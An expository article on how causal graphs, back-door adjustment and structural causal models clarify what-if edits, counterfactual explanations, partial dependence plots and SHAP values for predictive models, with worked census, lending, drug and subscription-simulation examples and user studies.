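# Using causal graphs to answer what-if questions about predictive models when the true answer is unknown

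## What a what-if question asks of a predictive model, and what a causal graph adds

A predictive model is a function fitted to past data. It takes the recorded features of a case, such as a person's age, schooling and working hours, and returns a predicted outcome, such as the chance that the person earns at least $50,000 a year. Employers, hospitals, lenders and courts use such models, many of which are too complicated to understand by reading them, so people probe them with what-if edits. They change one or more feature values of a case, run the model again and compare the two predictions. The result may be badly wrong as a forecast of what would happen if someone really made the change, because the model is fitted only to past data, where a feature can be associated with an outcome without causing it. Whether an edit matches what would happen in the world depends on assumptions about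 cause and effect. A causal graph records those assumptions in a diagram without cycles, where an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B.

### Editing a census record

In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe an open-source program they built at Google Research for this sort of probing. Their running example uses US census records and two models, a neural network and a simple linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They load records for 500 people and pick one on whom the models disagree. This person reported a capital gain of $3,411, and the network gives a score of 0.336 for the high-income class, so it predicts low income. When the user changes the capital gain to $20,000 and reruns the network, the score rises to 0.991 and the prediction changes to high income.

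The program can also search for the most similar person whom the network does classify as high-income. That person is slightly younger, works more hours a week, and has a capital gain of zero.

The program finds this neighbour by measuring the distance from the chosen person to the others in the loaded data, feature by feature. For a numeric feature, it divides the absolute difference between the two people by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset, which puts years of age and dollars of capital gain on a common scale. For a categorical feature, the distance is zero if the two people share a value; otherwise it is the probability that any two people in the dataset would share one. The user chooses whether the program then adds up these distances (the L1 norm) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Capital gains in these data run as high as 100,000,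 so their standard deviation is probably large and a gap of $3,411 adds little to the total. The neighbour is also a real record, unlike the edited person, who is invented and may not closely resemble anyone who exists.

Raising capital gain flips the network's prediction, yet the nearest person with the favourable prediction has no capital gain. Both results describe the network correctly. About 90% of people in the data report a capital gain of zero, and the network has learned that small gains go with lower income, large gains go with high income, and zero indicates little either way. Wexler and colleagues show this pattern with a partial dependence plot, which reruns the model on a case at ten evenly spaced values of one feature and draws the scores as a line. The linear classifier's score rises with capital gain, with no dip at small gains, and it put this person in the high-income class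 both before and after the edit. The two models give different answers to the same what-if question, so if those answers were forecasts about a person's earnings, at least one would have to be wrong.

Edits are still a very good way to find out what a model does. Wexler and colleagues report on a researcher at a large technology company who loaded 2,000 test cases for a model already in production, edited some values by hand and then turned to the partial dependence plots. The researcher had expected one feature to matter a good deal, but its plot was completely flat on every case the researcher looked at. A bug in the pipeline had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model when it served live predictions. In another company case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement, saw that one version's predictions were almost always higher, and traced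 this to code that swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error metrics had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared both the training data and the test data.

A group of MIT students fitted a linear classifier to a sample of Boston police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. For many records, the nearest case with the opposite prediction was identical apart from the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer was the most salient input, ahead of age, gender and race. That is a sound finding about their classifier, but to draw the same conclusion about policing in Boston, we would need to know that the officers faced comparable situations. Officers work different assignments, so an ID can reflect details of an assignment that the recorded time and place leave out, as well as the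 officer's own habits.

### Three questions in the same words

"What if this person's capital gain had been 20,000?" could mean what score the network returns on the edited record, how average income would change if someone changed people's capital gains, or what this particular person would have earned, given everything that did happen to them. These questions differ in whether they have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check a result against.

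Anyone with access to the model can determine the score by running the model on the edited record. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) includes among the basic assumptions of explanation methods that the model is given and deterministic, so its prediction for any combination of feature values is reproducible. Computing the score requires no claim about the world.

Past records may not reveal the average effect of an action. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop could find out by experiment but not from past sales data, because customers may behave quite differently at the new price. The association in the records may even point the wrong way. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in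 which every mechanism is specified, so the right answers can be computed. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and nearly all of them do. Doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the resulting records, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if everyone took the drug only 25% would survive, and if no one took it 40% would. A model given only the drug and the outcome would predict a 74% chance of survival for drug-takers, which is accurate for the people in its records. But a user who changed "no drug" to "drug" and prescribed it because the predicted survival rose would be recommending a drug that, if given to everyone, would kill more people than it saved.

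A randomised trial would expose the harm, because chance rather than resistance would decide who took the drug. But even a trial needs a well-defined action. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, cite the "effect of obesity" on heart disease as a classic failure to define one, since "having a body mass index over 30" is not one treatment. "Having a capital gain of 20,000" seems to have the same problem. A person can make that gain by selling shares, a building or a business, and there is no reason to expect these to affect earnings in the same way. They also mention interference, where one person's treatment affects another's outcome, as vaccines do. In that case, an experiment on a few people is a poor guide to the effect of treating everybody.

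Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, so there is no ground truth for the treatment's effect on an individual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this problem its standard name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader spends the year on either the new arithmetic programme or the old one, and the test score under the other programme does not exist. Holland considers an apparent counterexample, a light switch that one can flick on and off to see what it does. The inference works only if one assumes that the room behaves the same from one moment to the next, and one would be less sure of that if the light had been flickering by itself. Such assumptions are often very reasonable in a laboratory but harder to defend for people. The usual way round the problem is to estimate an average over many people instead,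 some of whom got the treatment and some of whom did not.

Even an accurate average effect can be wrong for an individual, as an example borrowed by Wang and colleagues shows. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you guess heads and lose. The average effect of guessing heads instead of tails is zero, but you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. We can work this out because we know how coins work. In general, the effect for an individual depends on how that person's outcome under one treatment relates to their outcome under the other. Wang and colleagues point out that even a randomised experiment cannot recover this relation, because we observe each person under only one treatment.

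In their drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate what would have happened to patients who went without the drug if they had taken it. About 2% of those who died would have lived, and only about 11% of those who survived would still have survived, so on the whole the doctors were choosing well. This three-step calculation is possible only because the example specifies every mechanism. No trial could produce these numbers, since it would have to treat patients who are already dead. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Roughly, for almost every system of causes, observational data leave some questions about the effects of actions open, and even complete experimental data leave some questions about individuals open. Answering those questions requires extra assumptions.

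### Two uses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has several meanings, which makes these questions harder to keep apart. Wexler and colleagues call the nearest person with the opposite prediction a "counterfactual example", and they warn that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the graphical theory of causation, uses the word differently. In explanation research, a counterfactual explanation states the smallest feature change that would have altered the model's output. In causal inference, an individual counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen.

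Shmueli and colleagues contrast causal inference with explanation research by treating every counterfactual as an IF–THEN statement whose IF part is untrue. Causal researchers choose an IF, such as a training programme or a price, and estimate the THEN, while explanation researchers start from a desired THEN, usually a favourable decision, and search for an IF that makes the model produce it. In the paper's recruitment example, a causal researcher asks whether race affects the chance of an interview, while a rejected applicant learns that the prediction would have changed if the résumé had mentioned Python and AI. Causal researchers report standard errors and check how robust an estimate is to their assumptions, whereas explanation researchers ask whether the suggested change is short, realistic and close to the original case. A change can meet the explanation researchers' criteria and still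 have no effect on the outcome.

Recent work still uses "counterfactual" as the explanation literature does. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines an explainer as a function that returns a set of partial assignments (values for some of the features) and calls each one a counterfactual. The definition does not refer to any outcome in the world. Usage also varies within causal inference, where many papers call any unobserved potential outcome a counterfactual, even one that appears only in an average effect.

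The two senses are easy to confuse. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of a refused loan applicant who learns that $5,000 more in savings would have meant approval. This is exactly true of the model, provided that the edit changed only savings. But it also sounds like advice, which is about what would happen if the applicant acted on it.

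### The parts of a causal graph

A lender might record three things about each customer: income, whether the customer holds a premium card, and whether the customer repays a loan. A plausible causal graph has an arrow from income to card, because the lender offers the card mostly to high earners, and an arrow from income to repayment, but none from card to repayment. Pearl stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions in such a graph lie in the missing arrows. An arrow means only that there may be an influence, of whatever size, so leaving out the arrow from card to repayment is what commits the graph to the claim that holding the card has no influence on repayment.

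A structural causal model also gives each variable an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. For a disease and its symptom, the equation might be symptom = β × disease + noise. This equation describes how the symptom gets its value. We can rearrange it to solve for the disease, but the result would not describe how the disease gets its value, because symptoms do not cause diseases.

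An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which removes the arrows into X, and leaves the other equations unchanged. A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this differs from observing that X is x. An observer records the sum and difference of two dice. If the recorded sum is 2, both dice show one, so P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. If the observer instead writes down 2 whatever the dice show, the dice are unaffected, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) stays at 1/6. A what-if edit resembles an intervention because the user overwrites a value by hand. But a model fitted to past records returns something like the observational answer, the outcome to expect among cases where that value occurred on its own.

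Three positions in a graph matter most for what-if questions. A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, motivated people sign up for job training more often, and they find work more often with or without it. A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome, as when training teaches a skill that gets someone hired. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are independent, but a truthful witness reports at least one tail. If the first coin is a head, the second must now be a tail, and if the first is a tail, the second is still fifty-fifty.

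These positions determine a graph's implied independences, which are statements that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path between two variables if the path runs through a confounder or mediator in the set, or if it runs through a collider and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in the set. If this blocks every path, the two variables must be unrelated. In the lender's graph, the only path between card and repayment runs through income, so among customers with the same income, card-holders and others should repay at the same rate.

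The lender can check that. Pearl notes that a single missing arrow is usually untestable alone, but that a graph's assumptions taken together often have consequences for ordinary data. The documentation of DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, recommends graphs because they make the assumptions explicit, so the software can test some of them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that causal graphs do not represent counterfactual outcomes directly, but show whether one can work out the effects of hypothetical interventions. Answering a what-if question about an individual also requires the equations, or at least some of their properties.

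### Comparing like with like: the premium card

Back-door adjustment is the most common way to get from a graph and ordinary records to the average effect of an action. To find the effect of X on Y, one looks for a set of variables S that meets two conditions. No member of S may be an effect of X, direct or indirect. And S must block every path between X and Y that enters X through an arrow pointing at it; these are the "back doors" through which correlation gets in without causation. When S meets both conditions,

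P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s).

In words, we find the outcome rate among people with X = x in each group s, then average these rates, weighting each by its group's share of the whole population.

To illustrate, suppose half of the lender's customers have high income. Of these, 80% hold the premium card and 90% repay. Of the low-income half, 20% hold the card and 50% repay. The card itself has no effect on repayment. For a thousand customers, the counts are as follows.

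| | With card | Of whom repay | Without card | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Low income | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 410 | 500 | 290 |

Repayment is 82% among card-holders (410 of 500) and 58% among the others (290 of 500), a gap of 24 points even though the card has no effect on repayment. The gap arises because 80% of the holders have high income, compared with only 20% of the others. The back-door formula keeps the repayment rates within each income group but weights them by each group's share of all customers, which is one half. With the card, this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The sum is the same without the card, so 70% would repay whether the lender gave everyone a card or took every card away.

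Suppose the lender has a predictive model and someone edits a customer's record from "no card" to "card". If the model uses only the card, its score rises from 58% to 82%. The prediction is sound, since 82% of card holders do repay, and it misleads only if someone takes the increase as a reason to hand out cards. If the model also uses income, the edit leaves income unchanged and the score stays the same, which is the correct answer.

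A partial dependence plot for a whole dataset sets the card to one value for every customer, runs the model on each and averages the scores. This is the back-door calculation with the model's predictions in place of the observed rates. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Zhao and Hastie with showing that the plot estimates a causal effect if the model's other features satisfy the back-door criterion. The model must also predict well, including for combinations of values that are rare in the data. The same adjustment corrects the drug example. Hypertension lies on the only back-door path there, and comparing patients with the same hypertension status gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it.

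But whether the condition holds depends on the graph, which the counts alone don't determine. The same table of a thousand people could arise if "card" meant a training course that the lender assigned at random and that raises people's income. Income would then be a mediator, an effect of the course, and the rule forbids adjusting for it. The 24-point gap would be the real effect of the course, which would raise repayment from 58% to 82%. A model with both features would still show no change when someone edits the course, because the edit holds income fixed and the course affects repayment only through income.

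*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves the general version of this. Ordinary partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects, the part of a feature's effect that remains when all other features keep their original values. To find the total effect, one needs to use a causal model to calculate how the change affects the other features, then run the predictive model on the updated values.

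Adding more features therefore doesn't solve the problem. Someone building a model to predict well will want every column that helps, and those columns may include mediators and colliders as well as confounders. Pearl advises great caution even about the common statistical practice of adjusting for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible, because some of them increase the bias. The census network may have a more basic problem. If people have capital gains because they earn enough to invest, the arrow runs from income to capital gain. Setting the gain to 20,000 would then not change earnings, and no choice of other features would make the jump from 0.336 to 0.991 evidence that it does.

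Verma and colleagues list the lack of a structural causal model as the first obstacle to using counterfactual explanations in practice. Most datasets come without one, and a complete one is almost impossible to obtain, although they add that a partial one can be enough. They also give an example of what can happen without a causal model. A lender's model uses income and years in the current job. It rejects an applicant, and the recommended change is a higher income. The applicant finds a better-paid job, which resets the years in the current job to zero, and the model rejects the applicant again.

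## The salary experiments: how people read what-if answers

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two online experiments to test whether people take counterfactual explanations of a model as claims about the world. They had reason to expect this, because people often use "if only" statements to express causes. In an earlier experiment they cite, a runner takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blamed the painkiller for the loss more when they knew of an alternative without side effects than when the alternative would also have caused fatigue.

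### Advice for a friend

The 93 participants in the first experiment imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked them for advice. They considered nine factors: education level, working in the private or public sector, hours of sleep, and whether an employee owns a smart watch, owns an office plant, gets expensive haircuts, wears expensive clothes, goes skiing several times a year or rents a penthouse. Tešić and Hahn chose them to mix plausible causes of a high salary (education, sector) with irrelevant facts (the plant, the watch) and likely effects of a high salary (the clothes, the penthouse). Renting a penthouse may predict a high salary very well, but it would not increase Tom's salary.

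Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group (30 people) read only that the factors are related to salary. The prediction group (31) read that an AI system uses these factors and predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000, which was close to the UK median. The explanation group (32) also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

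Everyone then answered the same questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The Expectation question was whether employees with, say, an office plant would also have a higher salary. The Action question was whether the participant would recommend that Tom get one "with the hope of increasing his salary". For some factors, the Action question included an instruction to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that a lack of either would not affect the answer. Participants also rated their confidence in their Expectation answer.

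Action ratings were higher in the explanation group than in either of the other groups (p < .001 for both comparisons, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ). The prediction alone had no detectable effect on these ratings (p = .74). The increase came from the less plausible factors. Ratings for education and sector did not differ significantly between groups (p = .12), perhaps because they were already high and had little room to rise.

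Expectation ratings followed a different pattern, rising when people learned of the system and its prediction but not rising significantly further with the explanations. Someone who learns that a system relies on office plants might reasonably decide that plants predict salary better than they had thought, and recommend one for that reason. If that alone explained the recommendations, the explanations should have raised Expectation ratings too.

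The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants in six groups of about 45. Three of the groups also received a warning note. The table gives the p-values for both experiments; those for the second come only from the groups without the note.

| | Expectation, first experiment | Expectation, second experiment | Action, first experiment | Action, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
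| Prediction group against control | .03 | .001 | .74 | < .001 |
| Explanation group against prediction group | .36 | .31 | < .001 | .02 |

The values for the second experiment come from the appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint. The main text instead gives the .02 for the comparison between prediction and control, but both differences in Action are significant either way.

### What the warning note changed

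The note for the explanation group said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations also describe correlations. Participants saw it before the task and again before the questions. It lowered the explanation group's Action ratings (p = .01), which then no longer differed significantly from the prediction group's. The other groups received shorter versions, which did not significantly change any of their ratings.

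So the note removed the extra effect of the explanations, but participants who saw both still gave higher Action ratings than control participants who had read a note of their own (p = .002, same appendix). In this experiment, the prediction alone had already made people more willing to recommend the actions, and the note did not undo that. This part of the result is less certain because the first experiment found no such effect of the prediction.

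*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) extends the idea of a note by proposing cards to accompany explanations. It describes what a loan applicant may read into an explanation, such as that it will stay valid if some of her other features change while she acts on it. That assumption can be false for a complex model.

### How much the ratings can show

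Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as relatively small: a person's group accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = .03). This may understate the effect, because the total variation includes the large differences between factors such as a degree and an office plant.

The effect size also points to a problem with the tests. Because the ratings were heavily skewed, Tešić and Hahn used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks and yields a statistic H. The usual effect size for it is η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k), for k groups and n observations. With H = 27 and k = 3, this gives .03 if n is 837, the number of ratings, but .28 if n is 93, the number of people. The tests therefore seem to treat each person's nine ratings as independent. They probably aren't, since some people are more generous with advice than others, and if so, the p-values understate the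 uncertainty. Tešić and Hahn had first fitted models that give each participant their own baseline, but dropped them because the errors were far from normally distributed. The main result appeared twice, which is reassuring, but p-values of .02 and .01 could easily rise above .05 after a correction.

It is also debatable whether Action ratings measure causal belief. Nobody asked participants directly whether a plant would raise Tom's salary, and someone who thought it almost certainly wouldn't might still recommend one because a plant is cheap and harmless. After reading nine explanations that all ended in a higher salary, participants may also have guessed which answer the experimenters wanted. But they generally gave the penthouse a high Expectation rating and a low Action rating, so they distinguished between predicting a salary and raising one. Whatever people believe, their willingness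 to recommend useless actions is a problem for anyone designing such explanations.

Both experiments were about salary, a subject on which most people already have opinions. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar domains, because the explanations raised Action ratings even where people thought the association was weak. That seems plausible but is still a guess. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* compares familiar and unfamiliar domains in four experiments, but its participants predict the AI system's next decision, which tests what they have learned about the system.

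No other group appears to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. In a related study, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. People who saw ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give a single alternative value for each feature, did not estimate prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Explanations that gave ranges of values did help. But no type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the system's output for a new house, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought causes high prices.

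### Filling the gaps in an explanation

The salary experiments show that people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, but not how they reach those conclusions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score and tried to use each to answer four questions: which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value helped or hurt the score, what would happen if the value rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

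All nine people correctly read from the counterfactual explanation what the applicant should change. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important for the original score. This does not follow, because an important feature can be absent from the smallest change if a small adjustment to another feature is enough. People made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it, and rarely concluded that the explanation did not contain the answer.

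Supplying the missing information did not reliably help. Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations on one screen, and some participants used the new ones to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never pointed out what participants had misread earlier. So the researchers built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and then provides one that can.

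An online experiment tested the Navigator chatbot with 316 people, who saw either a chart of how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score or curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. Some had only this explanation and a brief description of it, some also had a version of the chatbot that explained the limits but offered no alternative, and some had the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

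| | Feature contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. The extra practice may explain some of the gain, but it can't easily explain the Navigator's lead over the limited chatbot, whose users spent almost as long.

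The guidance clearly helped, although people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The online study did not include counterfactual explanations. Every question was also about the model, so the study did not test whether someone who understood what an explanation reveals about a salary model would still buy an office plant in the hope of a raise.

### Comparing similar people without a graph

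Counterfactual visualisation addresses the same mistake while people are still exploring data, before anyone fits a model. *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021) describes CoFact, a program that does this without a causal graph. Suppose an analyst selects people who are active on social media and sees that they are less happy than the rest. CoFact measures how far each inactive person is from the active group on the other recorded features, then splits the inactive people into a less similar half and a more similar half, called the "counterfactual subset". If people in this subset are as unhappy as the active people, something other than social media probably explains the gap.

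One of the paper's examples uses records of 1,500 criminal defendants. Those with a high risk score for violence were rearrested within two years much more often than the others. But defendants with low scores who otherwise resembled the high-score group were rearrested at a similar rate, which suggests that the score itself has little influence on rearrest.

Kaul and colleagues tested CoFact on 30 people, half of whom saw the counterfactual subset. Participants rated their confidence that a feature influenced an outcome on a scale from 1 to 7. For features that CoFact classes as weak, average confidence was 3.26 with the subset and 4.32 without it. The two groups did not differ significantly for strong features. When people who had started without the subset repeated the risk-score task with it, their average fell from 5.33 to 3.13. However, CoFact classes features by the size of the gap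 between the selected people and their similar counterparts, which is the same gap the chart displays. The study therefore shows that people notice this gap and adjust their confidence, but not that their judgments become more accurate.

Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, tried to score people's answers. They showed 32 people static charts of real datasets, with and without counterfactual subsets. The subsets improved broader predictions about what would happen if a variable changed (p = .001), but people took an average of 232 seconds to answer, compared with 131 with a single chart. For simpler predictions, such as what would happen to loan balances if credit limits rose, the subsets made no significant difference overall. The researchers checked these simpler predictions against the 5% of the data they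 had held back. That data could show only which balances go with high limits, so it couldn't confirm what raising a limit would do, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth for causal relations.

The same three researchers supplied one in *Beyond Correlation* (2024) by generating artificial health data from a causal graph of their own. Their program ranks variables for the user to explore, with the score

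½ × (D₁ + √(D₁ × D₂)),

where D₁ is the difference between the selected cases and their similar counterparts, and D₂ is the difference between the selected cases and everyone else. The second term vanishes when D₁ is zero, so a variable cannot score highly just because the selected cases differ from people unlike them. Twenty participants tried to pick the five strongest causes of mortality risk. Those with this ranking got about 1.4 more of the five right than those with a ranking by correlation (p < .0001), and took no longer. This is the best evidence that the approach helps, though it comes from ten people per group and one artificial dataset.

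People's causal beliefs also affect how they read charts. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed 70 people scatterplots that could be read as either a trend or a set of clusters. Participants tended to see a trend when they already believed that one variable affected the other. When a pattern contradicted their beliefs, they often explained it away with confounders or missing data. If people think of confounders mainly when a pattern surprises them, a program that raises the possibility of confounding every time is useful.

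But matching people on the recorded features does not guarantee that the back-door condition is met. In the social media example, Kaul and colleagues list time spent online and overall well-being among the features to match on. Both could be effects of using social media, and matching on them could then hide a real harm, just as adjusting for income would hide the benefit of the lender's training course. Without a graph, the program cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder.

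The method also cannot match people on something that nobody recorded. *Beyond Correlation* acknowledges that its artificial data did not account for confounders and colliders. Its running example is whether drinking coffee affects students' grades. Suppose that students who study for long hours drink more coffee and also get better grades, but the records leave out study hours. If we match each coffee drinker with a student of the same age on the same course, the coffee drinkers will still study more, on average. The gap in grades will remain and look like an effect of coffee. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of that misleading gap more precise.

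## A simulated subscription business where the true effects are known

In the coffee example, nobody recorded how long students studied, and we can't tell from the remaining records how far off that makes the answer. We can measure the error in a simulation, because whoever writes its equations knows every true effect. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, is part of the documentation for SHAP, a popular program for explaining predictions, and warns against using SHAP to decide what a company should do. The article simulates 10,000 customers of a company that sells a product by subscription. A model uses eight features to predict whether each customer will renew. The simulation also includes how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into, but the model isn't given these two variables.

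### How the customers behave

Each customer gets between zero and four sales calls at random. Every call counts as an interaction with the company and slightly raises the customer's need for the product, which otherwise varies at random. Customers with greater need use the product on more days. They also get smaller discounts, because the sales team saves its largest discounts for people who seem less interested. Heavy users run into more bugs, and customers with greater need report a larger share of the bugs they find. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers whose renewal comes soon after a product upgrade. The regional economy varies at random and affects only renewal.

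Dillon and colleagues draw all this as a causal graph with 17 arrows. Eight variables have an arrow to renewal. The other two, ad spend and the number of bugs reported, have only incoming arrows, so changing either would not affect any other variable.

Each variable also has an equation, which makes this a structural causal model. The equation for renewal starts from an index:

0.18 × product need + 0.1 × economy + 0.08 × monthly usage + 0.05 × discount + 0.015 × interactions + 0.005 × sales calls + …

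The remaining terms are a bonus for a recent upgrade, a very small penalty for each bug faced, random noise and a constant. The program multiplies the index by 7 and converts the result to a probability of renewal, 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × index)), so an index of 0 gives 50% and an index of 0.1 gives 67%. Product need has a standard deviation of about 1, while the economy and usage range only from 0 to 1, so need matters far more than its coefficient suggests.

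We can use the equations to calculate the effect of one more sales call on renewal by multiplying the numbers along each path of arrows between them, then adding up the results. The direct arrow contributes 0.005, and the extra interaction contributes 0.015. The call also raises product need by 0.1, which contributes 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. Greater need also leads to more usage, which adds about 0.0005, a smaller discount, which subtracts about 0.0003, and more bugs, which subtract less than 0.0001. These last three figures are averages because the equations for usage and discounts are curved. The total is about 0.038, of which the direct arrow contributes only an eighth. An increase of that size is enough to move a customer from a 50% chance of renewing to about 57%.

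### What SHAP shows

The renewal model is an XGBoost model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. SHAP divides each prediction among the features by means of Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a payoff among cooperating players. We start from the model's average prediction, reveal a customer's features one at a time, and record how far each one moves the prediction. The movement depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, write this for K features as

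φ(X) = (1/K!) × Σ [v(X and the features before it) − v(the features before it)],

where the sum runs over all K! orders and v is the prediction when only those features are known.

Suppose a model with two features predicts 60% on average, 70% once we know only a customer's usage, 75% once we know only the discount, and 80% once we know both. Usage adds 10 points if we learn it first and 5 if we learn it second, so its value is the average, 7.5. The discount adds 15 or 10, so its value is 12.5. The values always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this customer, which here is 20 points.

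In the subscription model, the three features with the largest SHAP values are the discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported. When Dillon and colleagues plot the values for each feature, customers who report more bugs look more likely to renew, customers with larger discounts look less likely to, and ad spend appears to help. All three patterns would mislead a manager. In the simulation, discounts slightly increase renewal, and neither ad spend nor reporting a bug affects it, though running into a bug slightly reduces it.

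A finance team can still use the model to forecast revenue, since people who report bugs do renew more often. But the same plots can mislead a second team that uses them to choose actions. That team would not add bugs to the product to raise renewals, but spending more on adverts sounds sensible, and the company might discover the mistake only after it had spent the money.

SHAP's results depend on how it fills in the features it has not yet revealed. Parafita and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. The usual "marginal" version fixes a person's education and draws age and seniority at random from the data, which ignores that a degree can lead to a more senior job. A "conditional" version draws them from people with the same education. This captures the effect of education on seniority, but it also changes the person's age, which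 a degree can't do. A third version, do-SHAP, sets education by an intervention, and this changes seniority but not age.

Under do-SHAP, any feature that does not affect the outcome, directly or indirectly, has a value of zero. Ad spend and reported bugs would therefore drop off the subscription company's list, but only because someone had already drawn a graph in which they have no effects. The graph and the data together must also determine the result of every intervention the method uses, and they don't for discounts because product need is unobserved. Less demanding versions also need causal input. With the R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025), the user supplies at least a partial causal order of the features and specifies which groups of features are subject to confounding.

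### When the model's curve is a causal effect

Partial dependence plots and SHAP plots are closely related. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the usual SHAP curve and the partial dependence curve have the same shape. Zhao and Hastie (2019) explain in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* when a partial dependence plot works as a back-door adjustment. The model's other features must include no effects of the plotted feature and must together block every back-door path, and the model must be close to the true relationship.

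The simulation's graph makes it possible to check the condition for all eight features.

| Feature | True effect on the index | Do the other seven features meet the back-door condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.1 from worst to best | Yes |
| Interactions | +0.015 each | Yes |
| Ad spend | None | Yes |
| Sales calls | About +0.038 each | No: several are effects of sales calls |
| Time since last upgrade | −0.38 from shortest to longest | No: ad spend is an effect of it |
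| Monthly usage | About +0.075 from none to daily | No: product need is hidden |
| Discount | +0.005 for ten percentage points | No: product need is hidden |
| Bugs reported | None | No: product need and bugs faced are hidden |

SHAP's curve for the economy follows the true effect closely because the economy is unrelated to every other feature and to both hidden variables.

Ad spend also meets the condition, but the model still gets its effect wrong. The simulation calculates ad spend by multiplying monthly usage by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99 and adding a large bonus if the last upgrade was recent, so ad spend summarises two real causes of renewal. XGBoost penalises complicated models, so if ad spend predicts almost as well as usage and upgrades together, the fitted model will rely on ad spend. Very few customers have high ad spend, low usage and an old upgrade, so the data contain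 little to correct this. Interactions have a similar problem because they are nearly a copy of sales calls. For both features, the causal assumptions are fine, but the fitted model is not accurate enough for the rare combinations of values that the what-if questions involve.

The plot for sales calls holds interactions fixed while it varies calls, so it misses any effect that calls have through interactions. Removing only interactions from the model would still hide part of the effect, though Dillon and colleagues say it would recover all of it. Nearly half of the effect passes through product need, which monthly usage, discounts and reported bugs all reflect, and the plot would still hold those features fixed. The article's code instead drops all seven other features. This is correct because nothing in the simulation causes sales calls, so a plain comparison of customers with more and fewer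 calls gives the total effect.

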